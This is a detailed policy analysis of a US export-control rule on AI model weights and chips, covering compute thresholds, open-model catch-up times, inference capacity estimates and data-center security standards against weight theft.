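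Under the preamble's version, a closed model would have stayed controlled until an open one caught up. Raschka (2026) measured that delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each major open model, Raschka counted the days between the release of its weights and the first time a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier, on 1 September. If Fable 5.1 took more than 10^26 operations to train, its weights would have needed a license for about two months.

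By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. This would not have extended the control on Fable 5.1, which would have ended when Kimi caught up. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 against Kimi's 337 and would still have been controlled. Judging by earlier open models, a new frontier model would typically have stayed controlled for two to four months. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind, but it would not have moved the threshold because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it.

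The answer depends heavily on the benchmarks used, and BIS did not name any. Epoch AI finds on its own index that open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Even two indexes from the same firm can give different results. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports an Artificial Analysis score of 55 for Kimi, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. By that measure, the release of Kimi's weights would have lifted the controls on three leading American models at once.

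The regulation's version could have produced a very different result. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Only the parameters in use require calculations, so the smaller number goes into BIS's formula:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is a lot of text. If Moonshot used 40 trillion tokens, the main training run took only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and later training would have had to take another 7.5 × 10^25 to reach 10^26. So someone could quite possibly match the best open model of late 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. In that case, the exemption would have covered only models that the basic threshold already left uncontrolled. Fable 5.1 could have remained controlled indefinitely, even though anyone could download an equally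 capable model.

BIS would have had to settle which version it meant. Exporters could classify their own models only by relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise they had to ask BIS for a ruling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, broadly supported the rule. But its comments to BIS, summarized in *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), recommended, among other changes, revising the definition of controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

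### How many models were above the threshold?

The rule controlled few, if any, model weights when BIS issued it. In the preamble, BIS calls models trained with 10^26 operations the "next generation", and it apparently had no released model in mind.

Later totals are estimates, because outsiders seldom have the numbers to put into the formula. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. To find models above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware for large training runs. It then searched for lesser-known models whose benchmark scores matched those of models known to exceed the threshold. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but because it uses benchmark scores to select some of the models, the resulting count is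 a poor test of whether compute predicts those scores.

The number of models above any fixed threshold was bound to grow. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is a tenfold increase in about two years, so a developer who kept up that pace and whose largest training run was 10^26 operations in January 2025 would have reached nearly 10^27 by December 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. At the same growth rate, a similar number might pass 10^26 around the end of 2030. Without the second exemption, or a decision by BIS to raise the threshold, a control meant for a few frontier models would have come to cover many ordinary ones.

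### Is training compute a good measure of capability?

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research that found performance improves with more parameters, data and compute. Epoch AI makes the same argument based on the link between training compute and benchmark scores. Critics of compute thresholds mostly accept this link but argue that it is weakening.

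Better algorithms are one cause. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. If the same gain held for larger models, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^25, well below the threshold. MIRI had raised algorithmic progress in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule. Its earlier *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* had urged BIS to update compute thresholds regularly to account for this progress and for improvements made after the main training run. The second exemption could not correct the problem because it could only raise the threshold.

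Export controls may have sped up the change. Fortune reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not "simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency. According to 4o4 AI's summary of *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, published by Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is surprised that closed developers' advantage in compute has not widened their lead over open ones. Lambert also thinks that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar benchmark scores, so benchmarks may understate the gap.

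BIS counted operations spent on reinforcement learning toward the threshold, but gave them the same weight as operations in the main training run, although a reinforcement learning operation may add more capability. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same base as K3, mainly by adding much more reinforcement learning, and the model came close to the best closed ones. A model can also do better by working longer on each question. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes this as a second way of scaling up, and finds that open developers had advanced quickly on it while their models stayed about the same size. BIS counted operations spent on inference only when they generated training data for another model.

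These objections matter less than they seem to for the closed American models that BIS mainly wanted to control. Companies at the frontier had strong reasons to combine efficient algorithms with enormous amounts of compute, so their best models would probably have passed the 10^26 threshold. The models most likely to combine high capability with modest compute came from developers such as Moonshot, which published its weights, so they would have been exempt under any threshold or measure of capability.

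The main practical defense of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it in advance. BIS noted that developers set a compute budget before training. They can therefore work out whether the finished weights will need a license and arrange storage and customers accordingly, whereas benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test. BIS also said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The second exemption made the rule less predictable because it relied on benchmarks. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations could expect to need a license when training ended, but could not know how long the requirement would last, because that depended on which models its competitors published.

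## Why did the rule control weights and chips together?

A government or company that wants an advanced AI model can train one or obtain one that someone else has trained. Training takes thousands of chips and several months, while copying a finished model's weights takes one file transfer. BIS controlled chips to make training harder and weights to make copying harder. If it had controlled only chips or only weights, a determined buyer could have obtained a model the other way.

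Someone who steals a model but has few chips can run it only on a small scale. This is another reason to control weights and chips together, but it comes mainly from outside analysts. BIS did not make the argument, and the chip limits it set for most countries were too generous to limit the use of stolen models effectively.

### What BIS said

In the rule's preamble (FR Tracker), BIS described models and chips as two sources of the same risk. It wrote that exporting advanced models, "or the means to produce them", to any foreign destination made theft or diversion more likely, even if the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country.

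BIS reasoned that the other parts of a model are useless to an adversary without the weights. An adversary without thousands of advanced chips cannot train its own weights, so it has to get someone else's, which the weight control was meant to prevent. BIS concluded that its controls would make access "significantly more difficult" for countries of concern, but did not claim they would prevent it.

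In this argument, the chip and weight controls support each other. Refusing to license American weights achieves little if the buyer can train an equally good model, and so does withholding chips if the buyer can download a model trained on someone else's. BIS came closest to saying so when it compared leaks of chips and weights. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and BIS thought the risk "even greater" with weights, which a thief could copy and send anywhere at once. Chip smugglers, by contrast, have to find new routes as controls spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States controlled exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and expects new controls to move it again.

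BIS also cared about who held the weights because someone who has them can remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who only sends questions to the developer's servers. Developers usually build in these safeguards to stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon.

BIS also meant the two controls to delay the spread of AI by similar amounts. It wanted diffusion to be "staged", with time to study each generation of models and develop protections before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread worldwide. It set the NVEU chip limits about one generation behind the frontier, and it planned to stop controlling a closed model's weights once an open model caught up.

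BIS also expected US developers to build large clusters abroad and store their models there to give foreign customers good service. Chip controls alone would have given BIS control over the data center but not over the model stored in it.

Officials said less about the connection when they announced the rule. In the press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. That goal explains the chip limits but not the weight control. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke more generally of keeping the most advanced AI technology from foreign adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners.

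### What analysts added

BIS's main example of the harm from stolen weights was a leak to a terrorist organization. It did not ask how many chips the terrorists would have, or argue that a shortage of chips would make stolen weights less harmful.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, made the points behind that argument in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024. He said that training may take tens of thousands of chips but produces only a file, and that anyone who gets the file can "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely" (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the usual chips for AI). He thought that leaks of these files, and of the methods behind the models, undermined American export controls.

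Heim also said that developers in a country short of chips run fewer experiments and might serve one million users when they could have served ten million. Fewer users bring less revenue and less data, which makes the next model harder to train. He added that a company with ten times as much compute as a competitor effectively has ten times as many AI agents working for it.

These points imply that someone who steals a model avoids having to train it but still needs the compute to run it. Running models was also taking more compute when BIS wrote the rule, because developers had begun to release models that reason at length before answering. Heim explained that a model that takes ten seconds to answer a question instead of one occupies the chips for ten times as long.

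Harithas, the CSIS analyst, read the rule as a "full-stack" approach that went beyond hardware to address cloud access and the theft of weights. The rule did have that scope, but BIS designed most of it around training. It based the NVEU limits on the size of training clusters and the weight threshold on the number of operations used in training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticizes US chip controls in general for focusing on training, arguing that they overlook China's growing capacity for inference. That capacity came partly from steady access to chips that were good enough to run models, such as the H20.

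BIS did consider inference elsewhere. In December 2024 it had restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and the preamble describes this memory as critical to "AI training and inference at scale". Heim thought the memory controls probably limited inference more than training, but did not think BIS had given that as its motive.

### The clauses that joined the two controls

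BIS had to stop people from using legally exported chips to train models whose weights it would not have let them import. People could do this by renting chips, because BIS interpreted the regulations to mean that giving a foreign customer remote access to a data center was not an export. BIS therefore put conditions on the companies that owned the chips.

Under the regulatory text archived by AGORA, a buyer using License Exception AIA had to sign a certificate agreeing not to rent the chips to a customer located or headquartered outside the partner countries for training a model controlled under ECCN 4E091, unless BIS gave permission. A cloud company in Tokyo could have trained such a model itself or rented its chips to a Canadian laboratory to train one, but it would have needed BIS's permission to rent them to an Indian laboratory for that purpose.

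Validated end users accepted a broader restriction, which also covered their parents and subsidiaries. They could not train a controlled model, "in whole or in part", outside the partner countries. They also could not rent out chips anywhere to train one for a customer headquartered outside those countries. The words "in part" prevented a company from doing most of a training run in Germany, a partner country, and finishing it in India, which was not one.

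This restriction would have been severe for a national validated end user. An Indian company with that status could eventually have owned 320,000 H100s in India, but it could not have trained a controlled model on them for anyone, including itself. Hosting one would also have been difficult, because another clause let validated end users store controlled weights outside the partner countries only in secure facilities that a partner-country company owned or operated. The Indian company could have run open-weight models and weaker closed ones on its own, but to host the newest American model it would have needed a company from the United States or another partner country to operate the data center. BIS was willing to let both large clusters and the best weights go to India, but it wanted a partner-country company in charge of any facility that held both.

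As an exception, a validated end user could fine-tune a controlled model outside the partner countries if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the allowance was 2.5 × 10^25. A US cloud company with 70,000 H100s in Malaysia could perform that many in about ten days with the chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, perhaps to adapt the model for Malaysian customers. The allowance grew with the number of operations used in the original training. A model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations could be fine-tuned in Malaysia with another 10^26, which equaled the threshold for a controlled model.

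A cloud provider with data centers only in the United States might have escaped all these conditions, since it needed no export authorization to buy chips at home. BIS addressed such providers with "red flag 28" in its guidance for exporters. A red flag is a warning sign that an exporter should investigate before going ahead. In the preamble's example, a US provider rents out its chips to train a controlled model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company, and the subsidiary receives the weights when training ends. If the subsidiary then sends them to its parent without the required license, the provider may have aided and abetted a violation.

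The warning in the regulation itself is broader, covering any help with training a controlled model for an entity headquartered outside the partner countries. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model, and if so apply for a license or tell the customer that it needs one. This duty to ask did not ban the training itself, so a Brazilian company's subsidiary in Texas could still have rented chips there, trained a controlled model and kept it in Texas. But the red flag let BIS reach remote training without treating it as an export, because sending the finished weights abroad now needed a license.

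BIS wrote no similar training ban for chips licensed under a country allocation or bought through the exception for small orders, though it could attach conditions to individual licenses. Without such a condition, an Indian company could have trained a controlled model on its licensed chips in India. The company would then have needed BIS's permission to give the weights to most other companies, because the foreign direct product rule covered those weights.

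### How quickly could a capped country train a model?

Suppose a capped country put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster and ran it at 40 percent of its rated speed:

50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.98 × 10^19) ≈ 5.06 million seconds, or about 59 days

The result assumes fast connections between all the chips and no long interruptions. Doing some of the work with 8-bit numbers would shorten the time, and splitting the chips among several owners would lengthen it.

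The country allocation therefore left a threshold-level model within reach. A government that could get its companies to pool their chips might have trained one within a year of receiving the chips. The allocation did limit how far such a country could go afterwards. Training a model with 10^27 operations would take the pooled chips 585 days, more than half of the three-year allocation period, while a frontier developer with 320,000 H100s would finish in about 91 days.

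For national validated end users, the chip limits did even less to prevent training. A company with 320,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in nine days, so the only barrier was the clause against training a controlled model. BIS could audit the company's records and revoke its status for breaking the clause. Revocation would have stopped new chips from arriving under the authorization, but the company would have kept its existing chips and the finished model.

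### How many copies of a model could it run?

The same 50,000 chips can run a surprisingly large number of copies of a finished model. Generating one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, since inference needs only the forward pass. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second in each copy:

2 × 200 billion × 50 = 2 × 10^13 operations per second per copy

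Chips run much further below their rated speed when they generate text than when they train, because they spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory. If each H100 achieves 10 percent of its rated speed:

(989 × 10^12 × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 10^13) ≈ 4.9 copies per chip

50,000 × 4.9 ≈ 250,000 copies

A copy here means one continuous stream of output, such as a chatbot conversation or an agent working on a task. Many streams share one set of weights in memory, so the country would not need to store the model 250,000 times. The estimate changes in proportion to its assumptions. Halving the utilization would halve the estimate, and using a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, would raise it to about 475,000.

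If people each asked ten questions a day, spread evenly over the day, and each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, 250,000 copies could serve more than 100 million people. With a reasoning model that wrote ten times as much per answer, they could serve more than 10 million, enough to cover everyone in Switzerland but less than one percent of India's population.

The chip allocation for capped countries was large enough that a country with a leaked model could have used it very widely. BIS made the allocation large because it wanted ordinary companies in these countries to benefit from AI, but chips that can run a hospital's model can also run a stolen one. In the capped countries, BIS therefore had to rely on keeping the weights from leaking.

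### Why China's position was different

China had no allocation, since BIS presumed that it should deny every application for controlled data center chips. Chinese companies had to work with chips they had bought before the controls, chips that fell below the thresholds, smuggled chips and chips made in China. According to ChinaTalk's interview, DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, had reportedly acquired 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the controls tightened. An A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the same two calculations can be made for this stock:

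| Chips | Time to perform 10^26 training operations | Copies of the 200-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 A100s | 464 days | 31,000 |
| 50,000 H100s | 59 days | 250,000 |
| 1 million H100s | 3 days | 4.9 million |

A Chinese company with only the A100s would have saved about fifteen months of training by stealing a model at the threshold. It would have had enough chips to run the model for a large research program or an intelligence agency, but far fewer than a US cloud company with a million H100s. Chips and weights were therefore both scarce in China, while a company in a capped country mainly lacked the weights. The argument that a shortage of chips reduces the harm from a leak applies much better to China than to India or Brazil.

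It was less clear how scarce chips were in China. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, said in the same interview that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which he thought could mean either that China had enough chips or that few customers wanted them. Heim expected little immediate effect on training, since systems at the time used around 20,000 chips, but thought the gap could widen if future systems needed millions.

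Two later developments changed the relative importance of weights and chips. By late 2026 Chinese developers had open models about three months behind the best American ones on one widely used index, so stealing an American model would have gained them less time than before. Meanwhile, a new US policy allowed some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. On the assumptions above, a million H200s could run nearly five million copies of a model, whether its weights were stolen, developed in China or downloaded.

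### Rented inference and API access

BIS deliberately left the biggest gap in the argument about scale. The clause restricting training by validated end users expressly allowed them to offer API access to AI models and to rent out chips for inference. BIS said it would prohibit these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States. It probably saw little point in stopping a customer from renting chips in Malaysia if the same customer could rent them in Virginia.

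A Chinese company could therefore have run its own model on American-owned chips in Malaysia. If it had rented all 70,000 H100s from the US cloud company in the earlier example, it could have run about 350,000 copies of the model, more than Malaysia's country allocation would support. The limits on chip ownership did not cap how much inference a foreign company could buy. Someone with stolen weights might also have tried to load them onto rented servers.

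API access raised a different problem. An analysis published by Just Security, an online forum on national security law, distinguishes between having a model's weights and receiving its outputs. An adversary with the weights can modify a model, study it or run it without restrictions. But an adversary can also benefit from the text or code a model produces without having the weights. For example, a foreign customer doesn't need a copy of a model to use attack software that the model writes.

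The best defense of BIS's choice is that a provider can stop a service but cannot take back an exported chip. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* argues that renting out chips allows more precise control than exporting them, since the provider can adjust or withdraw access as circumstances change. It recommends "know your customer" checks for anyone who uses more than a certain amount of compute. A developer that offers its model through an API can also keep its safeguards in place and watch for misuse.

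These advantages depend on providers knowing who their customers are and what those customers are doing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required validated end users to check on their customers and barred these end users from supporting military and intelligence entities from arms-embargoed destinations. National validated end users also had to give BIS a list of their customers twice a year. But an ordinary Chinese company could pass these checks and still add greatly to China's inference capacity. In November 2026, BIS issued a separate rule on remote access to chips in third countries.

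### Harms that need few copies

Some of the dangers that worried BIS most would not require a large data center. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13 of them. Two standard servers with eight H100s each could run about 80 copies on the assumptions used above. A single buyer was allowed about 1,700 H100s a year through small orders, enough to run 8,400 copies.

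An amateur who wants instructions for making a chemical weapon needs to run only one copy of a model, as does the terrorist organization in BIS's example, and no realistic chip limit could prevent that. Chip limits could still stop such a group from training such a model, so its main way to get the weights would be theft or a leak from someone else. This helps explain why BIS allowed small orders of chips but made no similar allowance for weights.

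Cyberattacks are an intermediate case. One copy of a model might find a serious flaw in a widely used program, but searching thousands of programs or attacking many organizations at once would take more copies. A chip shortage would slow a large campaign but would not prevent the first attack.

### Running a model gets cheaper

Any fixed chip limit also weakens as models become more efficient. Heim gave the example of a task that once took 500 hours of chip time and now takes 100, and said such gains make it hard to base national security policy on particular capabilities. With the same fivefold gain, 50,000 H100s could do the work of 1.25 million of the original copies, or 10,000 H100s could do the work of 250,000. BIS fixed the country allocation for three years, so the useful work it allowed would have grown throughout that time. Brookings, another Washington think tank, reports that Chinese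 laboratories have focused on making models efficient and cheap to run, partly because they lack compute.

The usual reply is that efficiency gains also help whoever has more chips. If each copy of a model needs a fifth of the compute to run, a US company with a million H100s can still run 20 times as many copies as a country with 50,000. It can also use the freed compute to run a larger model or do more reasoning for each question. *Ban the H20* argues that an early lead in inference capacity can compound, because AI agents help with the research that produces the next model. On this view, a country's advantage depends on the size of its AI workforce relative to other countries', and that depends on chips even if everyone has equally good weights.

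This reply works for economic output and for large military organizations, which might use AI for logistics, planning and intelligence. It is weaker for a task of fixed size. A military that needs 10,000 copies to plan its supplies does not need more because a rival has a million. Miller raised a related difficulty in the interview: if chip controls are meant to limit how many copies a country can run, the case for them becomes more about general productivity and less about specific threats. BIS had justified the rule mainly by specific threats.

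Mass surveillance, one of those threats, does need many chips. Suppose a government wants the 200-billion-parameter model to read 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) a day from each of a billion people. At the rate calculated above, this would take about 94,000 H100s. The true number would probably be lower, because chips process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text, and a smaller model could pick out the messages worth a closer look.

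## How did the rule try to prevent the theft of weights?

A license requirement works only on companies that are willing to apply to BIS before they export. It does not stop a hacker who copies a model from a data center or an employee who sells the file. Stealing a model was already a crime, and adding weights to the control list would not in itself have made servers harder to break into.

To prevent theft, BIS required companies that wanted to store controlled weights abroad, or to receive chips as a validated end user (VEU), to protect their data centers to a standard set out in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of its regulations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was for companies to store the most advanced American weights outside the United States "only under stringent security conditions".

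### What BIS required

The text BIS published starts from FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security requirements for commercial cloud services that hold its unclassified data. BIS added nine controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog on which FedRAMP is based, including round-the-clock guards, a security operations center and tests in which hired specialists try to break into the building. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year that the data center complied.

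The physical requirements included server rooms without windows. The operator needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed ways to detect tampering and a procedure to keep anyone from seizing the chips.

Controlled weights had to be stored on devices that no other organization used. Cloud companies often put several customers' data on the same machine, so a developer renting storage would have needed hardware reserved for it alone. The operator also had to keep usage logs and follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems.

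Operators had to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and run a program for detecting insider threats. They could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed destination. These destinations include Lebanon as well as China, so a former clerk in the Lebanese education ministry would have been barred from unescorted access. Someone who had worked for an ordinary Chinese company could still qualify after further checks.

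Validated end users (VEUs) had to meet additional conditions on ownership and on the custody of chips. BIS would check for ownership, control or influence from destinations under arms embargoes, using criteria from the rules for US defense contractors. A VEU also had to report investments from those destinations. If its shares traded mainly in a partner country, it could leave out stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a company worth $1 trillion, a $1 million stake is 0.0001 percent, and few companies can identify all their shareholders at that level. For each shipment of chips, the VEU needed a security plan with a documented chain of custody, and it had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering.

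BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with the three main paragraphs, which cover the FedRAMP baseline and physical security (paragraph 14), cybersecurity for AI (15) and personnel (18). BIS had stopped enforcing the rule by then, so the deadline had no effect. The supplement was still in the regulations in late August 2026, according to a copy on the website CustomsMobile.

### The six-month calculation

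The rule's most unusual requirement concerned how fast data could leave. A thief could copy a trillion-parameter model, which takes up two terabytes, in 27 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the connection is slow enough, the same theft takes months, which gives the operator a chance to notice.

BIS required operators to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, "directly or indirectly". An interface might be a chatbot service, an engineer's remote login or a backup system. The operator had to work out the output rate each one needed for its legitimate purpose, then monitor output and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights in six months or less at the capped rate, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API, which the operator had to review and secure against extraction.

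For the trillion-parameter model, six months is about 182.5 days:

182.5 × 86,400 = 15.8 million seconds

(2 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (15.8 million seconds) ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That is 127 kilobytes per second, or about one megabit per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. An engineer's remote login that could copy files faster than this would have had to be removed or limited to a few approved functions.

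A commercial chatbot would also exceed the limit, even though it sends only text. A token is about four bytes, so a conversation running at 50 tokens per second produces 200 bytes per second, and about 630 simultaneous conversations reach the limit of 127 kilobytes per second. BIS did not forbid faster interfaces, so a popular service could have kept operating. But its weights would have been protected by the narrow access its API allowed, because its output rate was far too high to prevent theft.

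Six months was a sensible period. On the index that Raschka used, open models typically caught up with a new closed model in two to four months, so a thief who needed six months would often have ended up with a model no better than the open ones already available for free.

The drafting left gaps, however. BIS applied the test to each interface separately, so two interfaces running at 100 kilobytes per second would each have passed, but a thief using both could have taken the whole model in 116 days. BIS also did not say what format to assume for the weights. A thief who first compressed them from two bytes per parameter to half a byte would have had a quarter as much data to move, which lowers the safe rate to about 32 kilobytes per second.

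For its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and found "heated debate" over limits on output. Some experts thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

### Who had to meet the conditions?

The rule did not require a developer to secure weights that it kept only in the United States, unless the developer was a validated end user. Storing weights in the United States is not an export, so the developer did not need License Exception AIA and did not have to meet its security condition.

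The condition applied as soon as the developer sent a copy abroad, even to its own server in London. The text in AGORA requires a facility receiving weights under AIA to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 whether or not it belongs to a validated end user. Perkins Coie points out that the exporter had to make sure of this before sending the weights. A California developer, for example, would have had to check a Japanese customer's data center.

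| Where the controlled weights are | Security conditions |
|---|---|
| United States, developer without VEU status | None |
| United States, data center of a VEU | Unclear |
| Paris, held by the French company that trained them there, without VEU status | None until it sends or transfers them |
| London, sent from California under AIA | Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 |
| Malaysia, data center of a US company with VEU status | All of Supplement No. 10 that applies to its type of VEU |

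The standard probably did not apply to American companies' data centers in the United States, though the text is unclear. Paragraph 14 covers "the VEU's datacenters" without saying whether this includes domestic ones. But VEU status authorizes exports to specific data centers, and shipping chips within the United States requires no export authorization. The paragraph on storing weights also seems to require the extra security only for facilities outside the partner countries. The question matters because the largest American cloud companies were the most likely to seek universal VEU status, so a broader reading would have brought much of the American industry under the standard.

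The conditions also did not apply to every large shipment of chips. A German company could have bought 100,000 H100s under AIA without promising any particular security, since the certificate it signed covered only who would use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security required the owner of the chips to apply for validated end user status. It recognized that other companies might own the building, guard it or run the software, and said it might ask the applicant for written assurances from them.

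Harithas describes the rule's approach to diversion as "a firewall with no backdoors". For weights, however, the rule left out the United States, where American developers did most of their work, even though a hacker in Beijing can attack a server in California as easily as a server in London.

### Which attackers could the standard have stopped?

The RAND report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably resist. SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL2 is enough against most professional hackers who are not making a special effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

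RAND lists measures for each level, so it is possible to see roughly where BIS's standard belongs:

| Measure | Level at which RAND introduces it | In Supplement No. 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centers | SL2 | Yes |
| Dedicated devices for weights | SL3 | Yes |
| Insider threat program | SL3 | Yes |
| FedRAMP High | SL4 | Yes |
| Limits on output rate | SL4, enforced by hardware | Yes, but software was enough |
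| Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it | SL4 | Not named |
| Four independent layers of security | SL4 | No number given |
| Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use | SL5 | No |

This puts the standard at about SL3, with several features of SL4. Those features don't provide SL4 protection, because RAND's levels are cumulative and an attacker needs only one way in. For example, an intruder who gains administrator privileges may be able to raise a data transfer limit set in software, but not one imposed by the physical capacity of the connection.

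The standard would therefore have been a serious obstacle to a criminal group, or to an employee trying to leave with a copy. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organizations in the same class of attacker, so the standard suited BIS's example of a model leaking to terrorists quite well. It was less suited to the threat from China, because RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year at the level SL4 is meant to resist. The standard might have defeated some of those, but probably not an operation that a major intelligence agency prioritized.

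Vetting had a similar weakness, since it focused on people with a past in arms-embargoed countries. RAND's examples of spies include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who claimed to have spied purely for money and whose employment history would have looked excellent. RAND also points out that a recruiter can lie about who wants the information. An employee who would never help China might help someone who claimed to be campaigning for transparency.

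A host government is even harder to keep out. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. BIS required a procedure for preventing the seizure of chips, but private guards cannot stop an army from taking them.

No developer could have met a much higher standard quickly. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was still setting out the steps that companies have to plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that operators could build with proven technology, including links that carry data in only one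 direction. But the design's limited connectivity and fixed software suit national security work better than a public chatbot.

### What developers did on their own

Leading developers were already making security commitments, which also covered weights stored in the United States. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls. One required two people to approve access to weights, and another limited outgoing bandwidth, based on the same reasoning as BIS's six-month test. Anthropic's standard was close to SL3. It was aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state programs.

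Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations applied to models that reached a given capability, so they do not show how well Google protected its weights at the time. Unlike BIS, both companies tied security to what a model could do. BIS's standard abroad applied in full to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and not at all to models below that threshold, regardless of how dangerous they were.

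Practice could be much looser than such documents suggest. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, but expected this to become rarer. RAND's SL2 already requires companies to keep weights only on servers. BIS's rule would not have stopped a researcher from keeping weights on a laptop in San Francisco.

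### Was an export rule the right tool?

The case against using export controls is that a model's need for protection depends on what it can do and who might steal it, and neither changes much when a copy crosses a border. A domestic security law could have covered the original and every copy an American company held.

Security standards also need constant revision by specialists, whereas BIS's experience is in judging exports. Supplement No. 10 incorporated specific documents by name, including version 1.0 of a set of federal cybersecurity goals, but RAND expected advice on AI-specific defenses to change rapidly. BIS could revoke a careless operator's status, but that would not recover stolen weights.

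Several alternatives were available. One RAND report looks at how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to comply with security standards. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends funding research, sharing intelligence with companies, and using federal procurement to require reports of security incidents. The Trump administration chose to develop technical standards. In July 2026 NIST published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats to AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. According to the law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out a request in the administration's AI Action Plan. Such recommendations can cover American facilities, which BIS largely left out, but they aren't binding.

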